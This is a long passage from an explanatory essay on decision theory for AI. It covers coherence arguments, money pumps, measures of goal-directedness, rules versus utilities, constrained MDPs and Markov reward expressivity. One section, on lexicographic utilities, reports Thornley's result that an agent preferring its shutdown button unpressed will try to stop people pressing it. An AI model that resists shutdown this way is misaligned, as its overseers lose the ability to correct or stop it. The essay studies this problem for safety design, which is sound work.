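The answer also depends on where one draws the line between goal and belief. Roger Dearnaley agreed that an agent with a definite utility function will refuse to change it, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. But he described a different design, proposed by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others, in which the agent tries to find out what people want and treats its current idea of this as uncertain. Such an agent might be 95 per cent sure that fetching coffee is worth +1, but see a 5 per cent chance that it has misunderstood people so badly that fetching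 it is worth −10²⁵. It would therefore not fetch the coffee, and would look for a safe way to learn more.

If an ideal utility maximiser has the fixed goal of doing what people want, its behaviour depends almost entirely on what it believes they want. Those beliefs start from a prior, and if the prior assigns zero probability to what people actually want, no amount of evidence will lead the agent to it.

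## Why some utility function fits even a robot that only twitches

AIXI's designer gave it a definite goal, and the open question was how much of its behaviour that goal determined. With most agents, we see the behaviour first and have to look for a utility function that fits it. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that whatever an agent does, some utility function fits its behaviour perfectly. This holds even for one of his examples, a robot that only twitches and has no apparent aim.

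### A function for every policy

Call the robot's policy π, and let the outcomes be whole histories. Now score each history *h* like this:

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ prescribes at that point} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proof that π maximises expected utility takes three lines:

1. A robot that follows π can only produce histories that score 1, so its expected utility is 1, whatever the probabilities are.
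2. No history scores more than 1, so no policy has an expected utility above 1.
3. Therefore no policy does better than π.

The proof doesn't depend on which policy π is, so it works for a chess champion or a rock. If the robot twitches at random, we can treat the output of its random number generator as one of its observations, which makes the policy a definite rule again ("left on a 0, right on a 1").

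Suppose the robot can twitch left or right, and has so far gone left, right, left. The utility function gives 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven possible sequences of three twitches. To extend the function to sequences of four, we need to know which twitch the policy prescribes next. One function fits a robot that will go left next and another fits a robot that will go right, and both fit the first three twitches.

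So a utility function can always record behaviour. This one cannot predict behaviour, because we must already know the policy to write the function down. We can't use it to steer the robot either, because it is only an observer's description and the robot doesn't use it to choose actions.

A constant utility function is even simpler, and it fits every policy. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which studies when a group of agents counts as a single agent, defines an agent as something that responds rationally to some utility function. The paper points out that a constant function then makes every variable in a model an agent, because anything the variable does is optimal if all outcomes score the same. It adds that such a description makes no false predictions, but no substantial ones either. Shah's function does single out one policy, but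 only because somebody has copied that policy into it.

### Trading in circles

Shah was replying to people who thought we could learn something about advanced AI from expected utility theory. They reasoned that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will accept a series of trades certain to leave it worse off. They concluded that very capable systems, which won't have this weakness, will act as expected utility maximisers. The philosopher Adam Bales examines this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and traces it to the AI theorists Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

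Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny to swap a food for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and £1. It swaps the apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, which leaves it with an apple and 97p. After 33 such rounds, it has an apple and 1p. No utility function over the three foods fits these choices, because the apple would have to score higher than itself.

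Philosophers call this a money pump. The trader can profit by charging for only one swap. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines swapping slices of pizza in a circle, paying a penny for the first swap and nothing for the rest, and ending up with his original slice. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such cycles to argue that the preferences behind them are irrational. The argument about AI instead depends on a prediction that capable systems won't have such preferences.

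The argument also has to cover all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the fruit cycle violates only one of them, transitivity. A theorem covering the general case would state that any agent we can't represent as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue a strategy that some other available strategy beats. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, complained that writers on AI safety had cited such theorems for about fifteen years, when none exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, contains nothing about losing money.

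Part of this dispute is about what counts as a coherence theorem. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses the term for any theorem showing that an agent must be consistent in some way or suffer some penalty, and results about cycles meet that looser definition. But *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to Thornley's post, states the stronger claim precisely and proves that it is false in general.

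An agent that violates completeness, because it can't rank some pair of options, can lack a utility function and still avoid losing money. Suppose an agent owns a violin and can't rank it against a painting. It can't rank the painting against the violin with a £1 charge either, though it prefers the violin without the charge. It might swap the violin for the painting, then swap the painting for the violin with the charge, and so lose £1 for nothing. It can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than something it has already given up. Yet no utility function over the three options fits its preferences, because the painting would have to tie with both versions of the violin, which would then tie with each other. According to Bales, Thornley has argued that no money pump supports completeness for AI systems, though Bales suspects that one does when the aim is only to model their behaviour.

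Bales finds that continuity is the clearest case of an axiom an agent can violate without a certain loss. An AI that regards infinite suffering as infinitely bad would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent chance of it, and the same penny to remove a chance of one in a million or one in a trillion. This violates continuity and may be a strange way to spend money, but it isn't a certain loss, because the AI gets a lower risk in return.

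He also doubts that capable systems would get rid of the weaknesses that money pumps do expose. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind of cycle as the fruit trader's. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Few people get rich by exploiting this, because they would have to know the preferences and control the things being traded, and there is usually an easier method, such as lying.

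Consistency also has drawbacks. Satisfying the axioms exactly over a detailed model of the world takes more computation than any real system has, and the effort could go into something more useful. An AI with cyclic preferences might not want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that prefers A to C will give up resources to get A when the original would rather have C. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, particularly in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them, but that we shouldn't expect them to maximise it fully.

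Even if they did, we still wouldn't know what they would do. Perhaps the fruit trader wants a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, in which case it has paid 3p to have the fruit it wanted at each hour. A money pump works only on an agent for which having the apple at the start is the same as having it at the end, so anyone who argues from a money pump has already assumed something about what the agent cares about.

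### Pressure from inside the agent

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that some utility function fits any behaviour, but argues that coherence arguments still bear on how AI systems will behave. To do so, they only need to make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, even if they rule none out.

Her main point is that an agent can look coherent to an observer without being coherent. She describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are standing still, so the same utility function fits both, but we expect the second car to drive off once the couple has settled the argument.

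Grace's other example is an assistant that buys somebody a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The client now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer can't rule out that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence, or that it likes prices with a larger sum of prime factors. But if it wants its client to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these two goals differently from one offer to the next, then it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards. That gives both the assistant and its makers a reason to change it, and a more consistent assistant might drive it out of the market.

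She guesses that such changes would usually make an agent more goal-directed, meaning that it would behave similarly across situations and gather resources. An agent that wavers between trading ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on about twelve than to come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, much as a company gets further under one chief executive than under three who keep reversing each other's plans.

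Grace does not claim that this makes advanced AI goal-directed. We don't know how strong the pressure is, and people still violate the axioms in Allais's lottery problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. If nothing inside the twitching robot resembles a preference, no pressure to change comes from the robot itself, though its makers might still want something more useful.

Her reply refutes the claim that coherence has no bearing on behaviour. But it does this by switching from a function that an observer fits to preferences inside the agent, and then the rest of the agent matters a great deal. The gym assistant could become consistent by turning down the upgrade and paying $5, or by turning down the discount and paying $7. Different utility functions fit the two results. Which one the assistant ends up with depends on how it notices the conflict and responds to it, so its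 utility function is partly a product of the rest of the agent.

### Functions that could fail to fit

Another reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that every object in the universe perfectly maximises some function. But it argues that when it is a *good idea* to model a thing as a maximiser, the thing's behaviour will seem goal-directed to whoever is modelling it. To find those cases, we need a utility function that the thing's behaviour could have failed to fit.

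If utility functions must score states of the world, which are snapshots, instead of histories, then none of them predicts certain behaviours. Suppose a robot in a corridor of three squares can stay where it is or move one square at each step, and its utility is the total score of the squares it occupies. It paces between the first two squares forever. If one of those squares scored higher than the other, the robot would do better to stay there. So the two must score the same, but then standing still would be just as good as pacing. No function over squares therefore predicts the pacing, though some permit it. If the robot instead walks to the third square and stops, a function that scores the third square highest fits, and it also predicts what the robot will do from a new starting point.

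How much this restriction rules out depends on what a state includes. If the state includes a clock, a function can reward being on the first square at odd steps and on the second at even steps, and pacing is optimal again. The restriction also excludes things people care about, such as whether somebody kept a promise, unless the state contains a record of them.

We could also insist on simple functions. Suppose that before each of ten twitches the robot sees a red or a green light, and that its responses follow no pattern. To write down Shah's function, we must list the prescribed twitch for every sequence of lights the robot could have seen by that point, which takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries. A goal such as "get to the third square" takes one line. Bales suggests that advanced AI systems might well have fairly simple utility functions, because these take less computation or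 because successful agents tend to favour simplicity.

However, simplicity alone doesn't distinguish goals from twitches. The rule "always twitch left" is as short as any goal, and so is the function that rewards twitching left. Length also depends on the language the function is written in. Leike and Hutter used this same dependence to construct dogmatic priors for AIXI. A better test is whether the goal describes the behaviour more briefly or accurately than a plain description of the agent's reactions does.

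### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It describes a "device" by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us to predict it. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is simpler to describe as an agent that wants to win at Go than as a device, because the device description is a long list of numbers.

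The experiment uses a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. On the device hypothesis, the triangle's next move depends only on what is in front of it and on its last move. There are 24 such combinations and four moves, which gives 4²⁴ possible tables of reactions, or about 280 trillion. On the agent hypothesis, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. The two hypotheses start out equally probable, and Bayes' rule updates their probabilities as the triangle moves.

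When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the calculation makes it almost certain that the triangle is a device. When it heads straight for the magenta balloon, an agent becomes about 900 times as probable as a device. An agent is also more probable when the triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, even though 36 would have been enough, because a simple reaction is so unlikely to get there at all. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains wall-following better than a desire to avoid walls does. For 100 random moves, which neither hypothesis explains well, the probability of a device is 0.92.

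The verdict can depend heavily on what counts as an agent. On one path, the triangle starts towards one balloon and then turns back for another. A device explains this path better if agents must keep a single goal, but an agent explains it much better if agents may occasionally change goals. The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. Given unlimited computing time, some device programs can calculate what any agent would do, so describing an agent as a device never adds more than a fixed amount to the length of the description. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer, and call their definition of agency relative.

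### Better than guessing

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares a goal with random guessing instead of with a table of reactions. The measure for a policy π and a utility function *U* is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

*D* ranges over the agent's decisions, Pa_D is the information available to the agent at each decision, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of actions it can choose from. The set Π_U contains models of how an agent with this utility function might behave. For each attainable level of expected utility, it includes the most random policy that reaches that level, so the set covers agents that perform poorly as well as perfect ones. The first logarithm is large when the model gives a high probability to what the agent does. The second is the value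 that guessing uniformly at random would achieve. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the difference between the two for the model that best predicts the agent's actions.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeking mouse also gives that move a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, the model's average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random gets 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

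Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the measure, since the unit of utility is arbitrary. The measure is also zero for any goal that the agent's decisions can't affect. But it has to exclude utility functions that score the agent's own actions. Otherwise every policy without randomness gets the highest possible score, and the robot that follows a fixed pattern of twitches gets the full 0.69 for each twitch. For the same reason, it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

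Even with suitable variables, the measure can indicate a different goal from the one the designer chose. In one experiment, an agent crosses a small windy grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As the goal area grows from one square to four, an optimal agent's score for that goal falls, because more policies would do well by chance. Its score for the best-fitting utility function over squares stays high, because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares and so appears to care only about those.

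Two almost identical policies can also score very differently if one early move takes them to different parts of the grid.

### What a testable claim has to fix

We can test the claim that an agent maximises a utility function only if the person making it says in advance what the function scores, excluding the agent's own actions. They must also limit which functions they will consider, or they can respond to any failed prediction by choosing a more complicated function.

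Bales adds that we must also limit which beliefs we can attribute to the agent. Otherwise, if a mouse always walks away from the cheese, we can still say that it loves cheese and always believes the cheese is on the other side. We also need some account of the agent's competence, because a mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time is neither a perfect maximiser nor a random walker.

Jørgensen and colleagues also require what they call a non-trivial agent to change its policy in response to at least one change in how the rest of the system works. This excludes a robot whose policy never changes, but it doesn't exclude the constant utility function, which would still fit a robot that did adapt.

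Most of these conditions describe what the agent can affect, what it believes and how well it plans, rather than its utility function. They are constraints of the same kind as those that kept the commuter from taking a taxi. A utility function can therefore be proved wrong only as part of a larger claim about the agent, and when a prediction fails, any part of that claim may be at fault. Bales wonders whether knowing enough about an AI's goals to make expected utility theory informative might be more useful than the theory itself. He recommends using expected utility alongside other models.

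But the utility function can still add something the constraints don't supply. If the triangle really was heading for the magenta balloon, and we move that balloon to the other side of the grid, we can work out the triangle's new path straight away, while a table of reactions fitted to the old path would mostly predict the old path again. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that interventions like this might separate an agent's true goals from ones that merely fit its behaviour, and leaves the test to future work.

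## Whether the rules of a polite guest or a cautious robot can be rewritten as utilities

A utility function scores results, but people and machines often follow rules about how they may achieve those results. A polite guest leaves the last apple, and an engineer forbids a robot to exceed a certain level of risk. Such rules are constraints in the everyday sense, because they remove options the agent would otherwise have. If we can rewrite every rule as a utility function that gives low scores for breaking it, then rules are not a separate influence on behaviour. Economists, moral philosophers and computer scientists have tried to find out which rules we can rewrite this way.

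### The last apple

The polite guest comes from the economist Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). She takes an apple from the fruit basket if there are two, but goes without if only one is left.

The guest's choices violate a condition that economists call property α, which says that if a menu shrinks but still includes the option someone chose, they should choose it again. When she can take apple 1, apple 2 or nothing, she takes apple 1. Without apple 2, she takes nothing. No utility function over these three options fits both choices, because apple 1 would have to score at least as high as taking nothing to explain the first choice, and lower to explain the second. Her preference between apple 1 and nothing is menu-dependent, meaning that it changes with what else is on offer.

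When an agent picks exactly one option from every possible menu, a single ranking fits all her choices if and only if those choices always satisfy property α.

Sen saw nothing inconsistent in the guest's choices, since she both likes apples and has manners. He argued that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent just by comparing them with one another. We also have to know something about the person, such as their aims or the norms they accept.

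Beliefs can produce the same pattern. In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance. If the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, he stays at home. An option he doesn't want has changed his choice between the other two, because he learns something about the host from the offer. Suppose that tea in a house without drugs is worth 10 to him, staying at home 5, and tea in a house with drugs 0. If he thinks the house is 95 per cent likely to be free of drugs, the invitation is worth 9.5 and he goes. Once he is offered cocaine, he knows there are drugs in the house, so tea there is worth 0 and he stays at home. His utilities are the same throughout, so a violation of property α doesn't prove that someone is following a rule.

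In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen considered an agent who first rules out the options she won't allow herself, then takes the best of the rest. A preference ranking can always reproduce her choices if it may change from menu to menu, because we can put the options she rules out at the bottom each time. A single ranking is enough if the rule forbids the same options on every menu. For example, a vegetarian who can always decline to eat behaves exactly like someone who ranks every meat dish below going hungry. But the guest's rule forbids apple 1 on one menu and permits it on another, where she takes it, so no single ranking can reproduce her choices.

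A utility function built to mimic a rule can also be wrong about choices it wasn't fitted to. Sen stressed that people can care about who makes the choice. A guest who wouldn't take the last apple herself may eat it with pleasure if the host puts it on her plate, whereas someone who preferred no apple to the last one would leave it.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, separate the rule from the ranking. They write a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option forbidden on that menu. The guest's list has one entry, which forbids apple 1 when it is the only apple on the menu. They then look for a ranking that explains her choices among the permitted options, and ranking any apple above nothing does so.

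This account makes testable predictions. If the guest also took nothing when the basket held three apples, no ranking would fit, because she would have preferred an apple to nothing on one menu and nothing to the same apple on another, and the norm forbids neither choice. But the test works only if we know the norm before we see the choices. Otherwise we can list everything the agent doesn't choose as forbidden, and any behaviour passes.

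### Renaming the outcome

Defenders of utility theory usually reply that Sen described the options too coarsely. Taking one of two apples and taking the last apple are different outcomes, since the second leaves none for anyone else. If we assign a utility of 2 to taking an apple and leaving another, 1 to going without and 0 to taking the last apple, the guest maximises utility on both occasions.

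The philosopher John Broome examined this kind of reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using a traveller called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than climb in the Alps, because climbing frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather climb than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a circle, like those of the trader who paid for each swap of fruit. The circle disappears if we split staying at home into two outcomes, depending on which trip he turned down. He then ranks staying at home after turning down Rome first, followed by visiting Rome, climbing, and staying at home after turning down the mountains.

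If we may split outcomes whenever we like, nobody's preferences are circular and the axioms rule nothing out. Broome's rule is to distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This lets Maurice split an outcome if it is reasonable to mind being a coward. It does not let someone split outcomes by whether he heard the options in alphabetical order, even if his preferences depend on it.

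To apply this rule, we need a view about which differences are worth caring about. Many economists hoped to avoid needing one by taking people's tastes as given. Broome defended utility theory and Sen attacked its consistency conditions, but both needed a standard from outside the choices. Someone who only wants to predict choices could treat outcomes as different wherever the agent herself sees a difference that matters, reasonable or not. That works if there is other evidence of what she cares about, such as how she acts when one chair is left in a crowded room.

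Splitting outcomes also creates pairs of outcomes that nobody can ever choose between. Completeness requires Maurice to rank staying at home after turning down Rome against staying at home after turning down the mountains. No menu can offer him both, because each description specifies which alternative was on the menu. We can infer from his other preferences that he prefers the first, but only by assuming transitivity, the axiom he seemed to violate.

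Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, considers the argument that a person's choices define a single utility function. He answers that a function derived from those choices is useless unless it also predicts what the person does in another context. His example is the opening of a chess game, where players can't calculate far enough ahead to find a win, so they rely on rough indicators such as the number of pieces and control of the central squares. How a player trades these off varies with the position and the opponent, and might differ even if the same two players reached the same position again. Edmonds concludes that the trade-off is more likely a result of the player's decision-making than the motive behind it.

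By this standard, the guest's new utility function does fairly well. It predicts that she will take an apple from a basket of three or of ten. But it doesn't predict what she will do about the last chair or the last slice of cake, which anyone who knew her rule could. It also differs from the rule if she arrives famished and eating any apple is worth 5 more to her. The last apple then scores 5 and going without still scores 1, so the function predicts that she will take it, whereas a guest who kept strictly to the rule would leave it and go hungry.

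### Moral rules as goals

Moral philosophers have had a similar dispute. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Others believe we must keep some rules even when breaking them would do more good, such as a rule against killing one person to save two. To "consequentialize" a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that the act with the best outcome is always the one the theory requires. If philosophers can do this to every moral theory, consequentialism doesn't rule any of them out.

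Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that they can't. He takes consequentialism to require one ranking of possible worlds, the same for everyone, on which an act is right if no alternative leads to a better world. He splits this requirement into three conditions and describes theories that violate each one.

Egoism violates the condition he calls agent-neutrality. Under egoism, Alice and Bob should each bring about whatever is best for themselves. If both can choose between the same two worlds and their interests conflict, no single ranking of worlds makes both choices right.

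Theories that allow moral dilemmas also cannot be recast. Suppose someone can keep only one of two promises, and the theory holds that she does wrong whatever she does. In any ranking of finitely many worlds, at least one world has no other ranked above it, so a consequentialist must call some act right. Brown's remaining condition, dominance, requires roughly that a theory's verdicts on different sets of options be consistent with one another. It excludes a theory on which, when only two options are available, A is right and B wrong, B is right and C wrong, and C is right and A wrong.

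Some philosophers avoid the first problem by giving each person her own ranking of worlds. Anyone who wants to predict behaviour can accept this easily, since a utility function already belongs to one agent. Egoism is then easy to recast as a utility function, and so is a simple rule against killing, because Alice's ranking can put the worlds in which she kills at the bottom.

Suppose Alice can kill one person now to stop herself from killing two tomorrow. A rule against killing forbids it, but a ranking of outcomes by how many people Alice kills favours it. To match the rule, her ranking has to treat a killing she commits *now* as worse than any number she would commit later. She then needs a new ranking every day, even though the rule stays the same.

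### A robot with a hazard limit

Engineers often write rules for machines as numerical limits, so it is possible to check exactly whether a utility could replace such a rule. Suppose that at each step a robot can go fast, for a reward of 1 and 1 unit of hazard, or go slowly, for no reward and no hazard. Its designer wants it to get as much reward as possible while keeping the expected hazard to an average of at most 0.3 a step. If the robot goes fast with probability *p*, its average reward and average hazard are both *p*, so the best permitted policy is to go fast 30 per cent of the time.

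The natural way to turn this limit into a utility is to charge for hazard, as a government might tax pollution instead of capping it. At a price of λ per unit, going fast is worth 1 − λ and going slowly is worth 0, so the robot's average score is

$$p\,(1-\lambda)$$

No penalty makes the policy the designer wants, going fast 30 per cent of the time, the robot's single best option. The robot does best by always going fast if the penalty is below 1, and by always going slowly if it is above 1. If the penalty is exactly 1, every policy scores 0, so the robot has no reason to go fast 30 per cent of the time rather than always.

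Changing the scores of the two actions can't make the robot prefer a mix of them. An agent that maximises expected utility will mix two actions only if it values them equally, and then it is just as willing to take either one every time. To make it prefer the mix, we have to write the policy into the function, as with the twitching robot. For example, we can let the robot see the roll of a ten-sided die and give a history a score of 1 if the robot goes fast on exactly the rolls 1, 2 and 3. But if a new bumper halves the hazard of going fast, the limit allows the robot to go fast 60 per cent of the time, while the function still rewards it for going fast 30 per cent of the time.

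Szepesvári (2020) explains the general problem in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The current state and the agent's action determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. In a constrained MDP, the agent has several reward functions and maximises the total of one while keeping the totals of the others above set levels. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but in a constrained MDP the best policy may have to randomise. In that case, even if the rewards are combined into a weighted sum with ideal weights, the best policy is only one of infinitely many that maximise the sum.

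He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, so Bob's strategy gives her no reason to randomise. She should randomise only because Bob could otherwise change his strategy and exploit her.

The remedy is to let the penalty respond in the same way. It rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while the robot is below it, and the robot keeps adjusting its policy to the current penalty. Szepesvári simulated this on a problem much like the robot's, in which the best policy was an even mix of two actions. When the penalty adjusted quickly and the policy slowly, the policy settled on the even mix after some oscillation. When he swapped the speeds, the penalty settled at its ideal value but the policy kept swinging from one extreme to the other, so the agent did the wrong thing even with the right penalty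 built into its goal. He noted that almost all published learning methods of this kind adjusted the policy quickly and the penalty slowly.

A limit on averages can also make the best action depend on what might have happened but didn't. In another of his examples, an agent starts in a left or a right state and can see which one it is in. Only its next step counts. On the left, it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward but −1 on the constrained one. On the right, it earns 1 on both. The constrained reward must average at least zero. If the agent is certain to start on the left, it must always stay there. If it starts there with probability 0.8, it should stay only three-quarters of the time, because the constrained reward it would have earned on the right offsets the loss from sometimes moving on the left.

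Independence is supposed to exclude preferences like these, and the robot's designer violates it too. She prefers always going slowly to always going fast, because always going fast is forbidden. But her preference reverses when each option makes up only 20 per cent of a mixture and going slowly makes up the other 80 per cent. With the first mixture the robot still never goes fast, while with the second it goes fast 20 per cent of the time, which is permitted and earns more.

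She also violates Continuity. She prefers going fast 30 per cent of the time to never going fast, and never going fast to always going fast. Continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst of these policies to be exactly as good as never going fast. No mixture is, because adding even a little of the worst policy to the best one breaks the limit. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) found both violations in a similar problem with four possible histories.

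A limit on what the robot does is much easier to recast as a utility function. Suppose it may take at most three fast steps in a run of ten. We can set the utility of each history to its number of fast steps if that number is three or fewer, and to −1 otherwise. The best histories are then the 120 with exactly three fast steps, and a robot with this utility function will produce one of them. The policy of going fast with probability 0.3 at every step breaks the limit in about 35% of runs.

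The hard limit divides histories into permitted and forbidden ones, and a function that scores histories can do the same. A shopper's budget similarly divides baskets of goods into those she can afford and those she can't. But the limit on average hazard applies to probabilities, so no single history can satisfy or violate it.

### Rules that nothing may outweigh

Some rules are meant to hold whatever the robot could gain by breaking them. For example, a designer may want an AI system to shut down when someone tells it to. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that evading the instruction would have to be infinitely worse than any failure at the task, which an ordinary utility function can't express.

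Benavoli and colleagues propose lexicographic utilities, which give each outcome a list of numbers. The agent looks at the second number only to break ties on the first. The first number covers the shutdown instruction and the second covers the task. The first has to depend on what the person says, so that the agent prefers to shut down if she says "shut down" and to stay on if she says "don't". Otherwise, as Thornley showed, the agent will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to get them to press it if it prefers the opposite. Benavoli and colleagues add that a preference that depends on the instruction in this way is simple to describe but hard to learn from data about people's choices.

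Lexicographic utilities give up Continuity but keep Independence, so they can't express the robot's hazard limit. If the robot put hazard first and earnings second, it would never go fast, because no amount of money would make it accept any hazard. The shutdown rule has a similar problem if every action carries some tiny chance of breaking it. The agent would always take the action least likely to break the rule, and the task would matter only when two actions were exactly equally likely to break it.

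A large finite penalty can often replace a lexicographic rule. Suppose the robot can never gain more than 10 units of utility by taking a riskier action, and that whenever two actions have different chances of breaking the rule, the difference is at least one in a million. Any penalty above 10 million units then leads to the same choices as the lexicographic rule. But the designer has to know both bounds, which depend on the robot's surroundings and abilities rather than on what she wants.

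### One pill a day

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the reward function is Markov, meaning that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) showed that Markov rewards can't express every task, using an example with only two states and two actions. Suppose a nursing robot must give a patient exactly one pill a day, in the morning or the evening. Its states are morning and evening, and in each it can give a pill (*a*) or not (*b*). Both "*a* then *b*" and "*b* then *a*" are fine, but "*a* then *a*" is an overdose and "*b* then *b*" is a missed dose.

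Write *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the rewards in the morning and evening, γ for the weight on the evening, and *M* for the highest total the robot can get. If both good days are optimal, each earns *M*, so together they earn 2*M*. Regrouping the four rewards gives

$$[r_1(a)+\gamma r_2(b)]+[r_1(b)+\gamma r_2(a)] = [r_1(a)+\gamma r_2(a)]+[r_1(b)+\gamma r_2(b)] = 2M$$

Neither bracket on the right can exceed *M*, so both equal *M*, and the overdose and the missed dose are optimal too.

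Requiring only that both good days score higher than both bad ones doesn't help, because the two pairs have the same combined total whatever the rewards are. Abel and colleagues prove that no rewards work in their example, whatever the discount rate and however the actions move the agent between the two states.

The designer can still get the robot to behave well. If she sets the reward at 1 for giving a pill in the morning and −1 for giving one in the evening, the single best policy is to give a pill only in the morning. But she can't convey that either time is acceptable. This matters if she wants something else to decide between them, such as when the patient wakes up.

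One solution is to add memory by splitting the evening into two states, according to whether the patient has already had a pill. We can then give a reward of 1 for a first pill and −1 for a second. If we ignore discounting, both good days now total 1 and both bad days total 0. Another solution is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of policies that don't randomise, some collection of reward signals characterises that set. For the nursing robot, it is enough to require at least one pill a day and at most one, which makes the task a constrained problem again.

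Tasks like this are not rare. For each setting they tried, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function that made exactly those policies optimal. Such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. They tried it on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the robot slips sideways 35 per cent of the time. The two acceptable policies are so cautious that, next to the fire, the robot aims sideways and relies on slipping to make progress. An agent trained on the procedure's reward function quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different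 behaviour. A per-step reward can therefore produce a very particular kind of caution, but here the designers first had to specify the acceptable policies.

### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They define a goal as a preference over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. If the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some utility function over histories represents it, and a designer can always turn that utility into a reward by rewarding each step with the change in utility it makes. In the pill example, let the utility be 1 if the patient has had exactly one pill so far and 0 otherwise. The reward is then 1 for the first pill and −1 for a second, as in the version with memory. But such a reward can depend on the whole history, so in general whoever calculates it must remember all of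 it.

To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, the goal must also satisfy a fifth axiom. Take any two histories and put the same step *t* in front of both. The strength of the preference between them may shrink, but only by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 that depends on that step and nothing else. A goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if there is a reward function *r* such that

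$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where *t·h* is the history *h* with the step *t* in front. A later version of the paper comes with a formal proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The nursing robot's goal violates the fifth axiom. Giving a pill in the evening is better if the robot gave none that morning, and worse if it already gave one. If either evening option is better by itself, one of the two mornings reverses that preference, which multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can't do. If neither option is better by itself, multiplying can't create a preference either.

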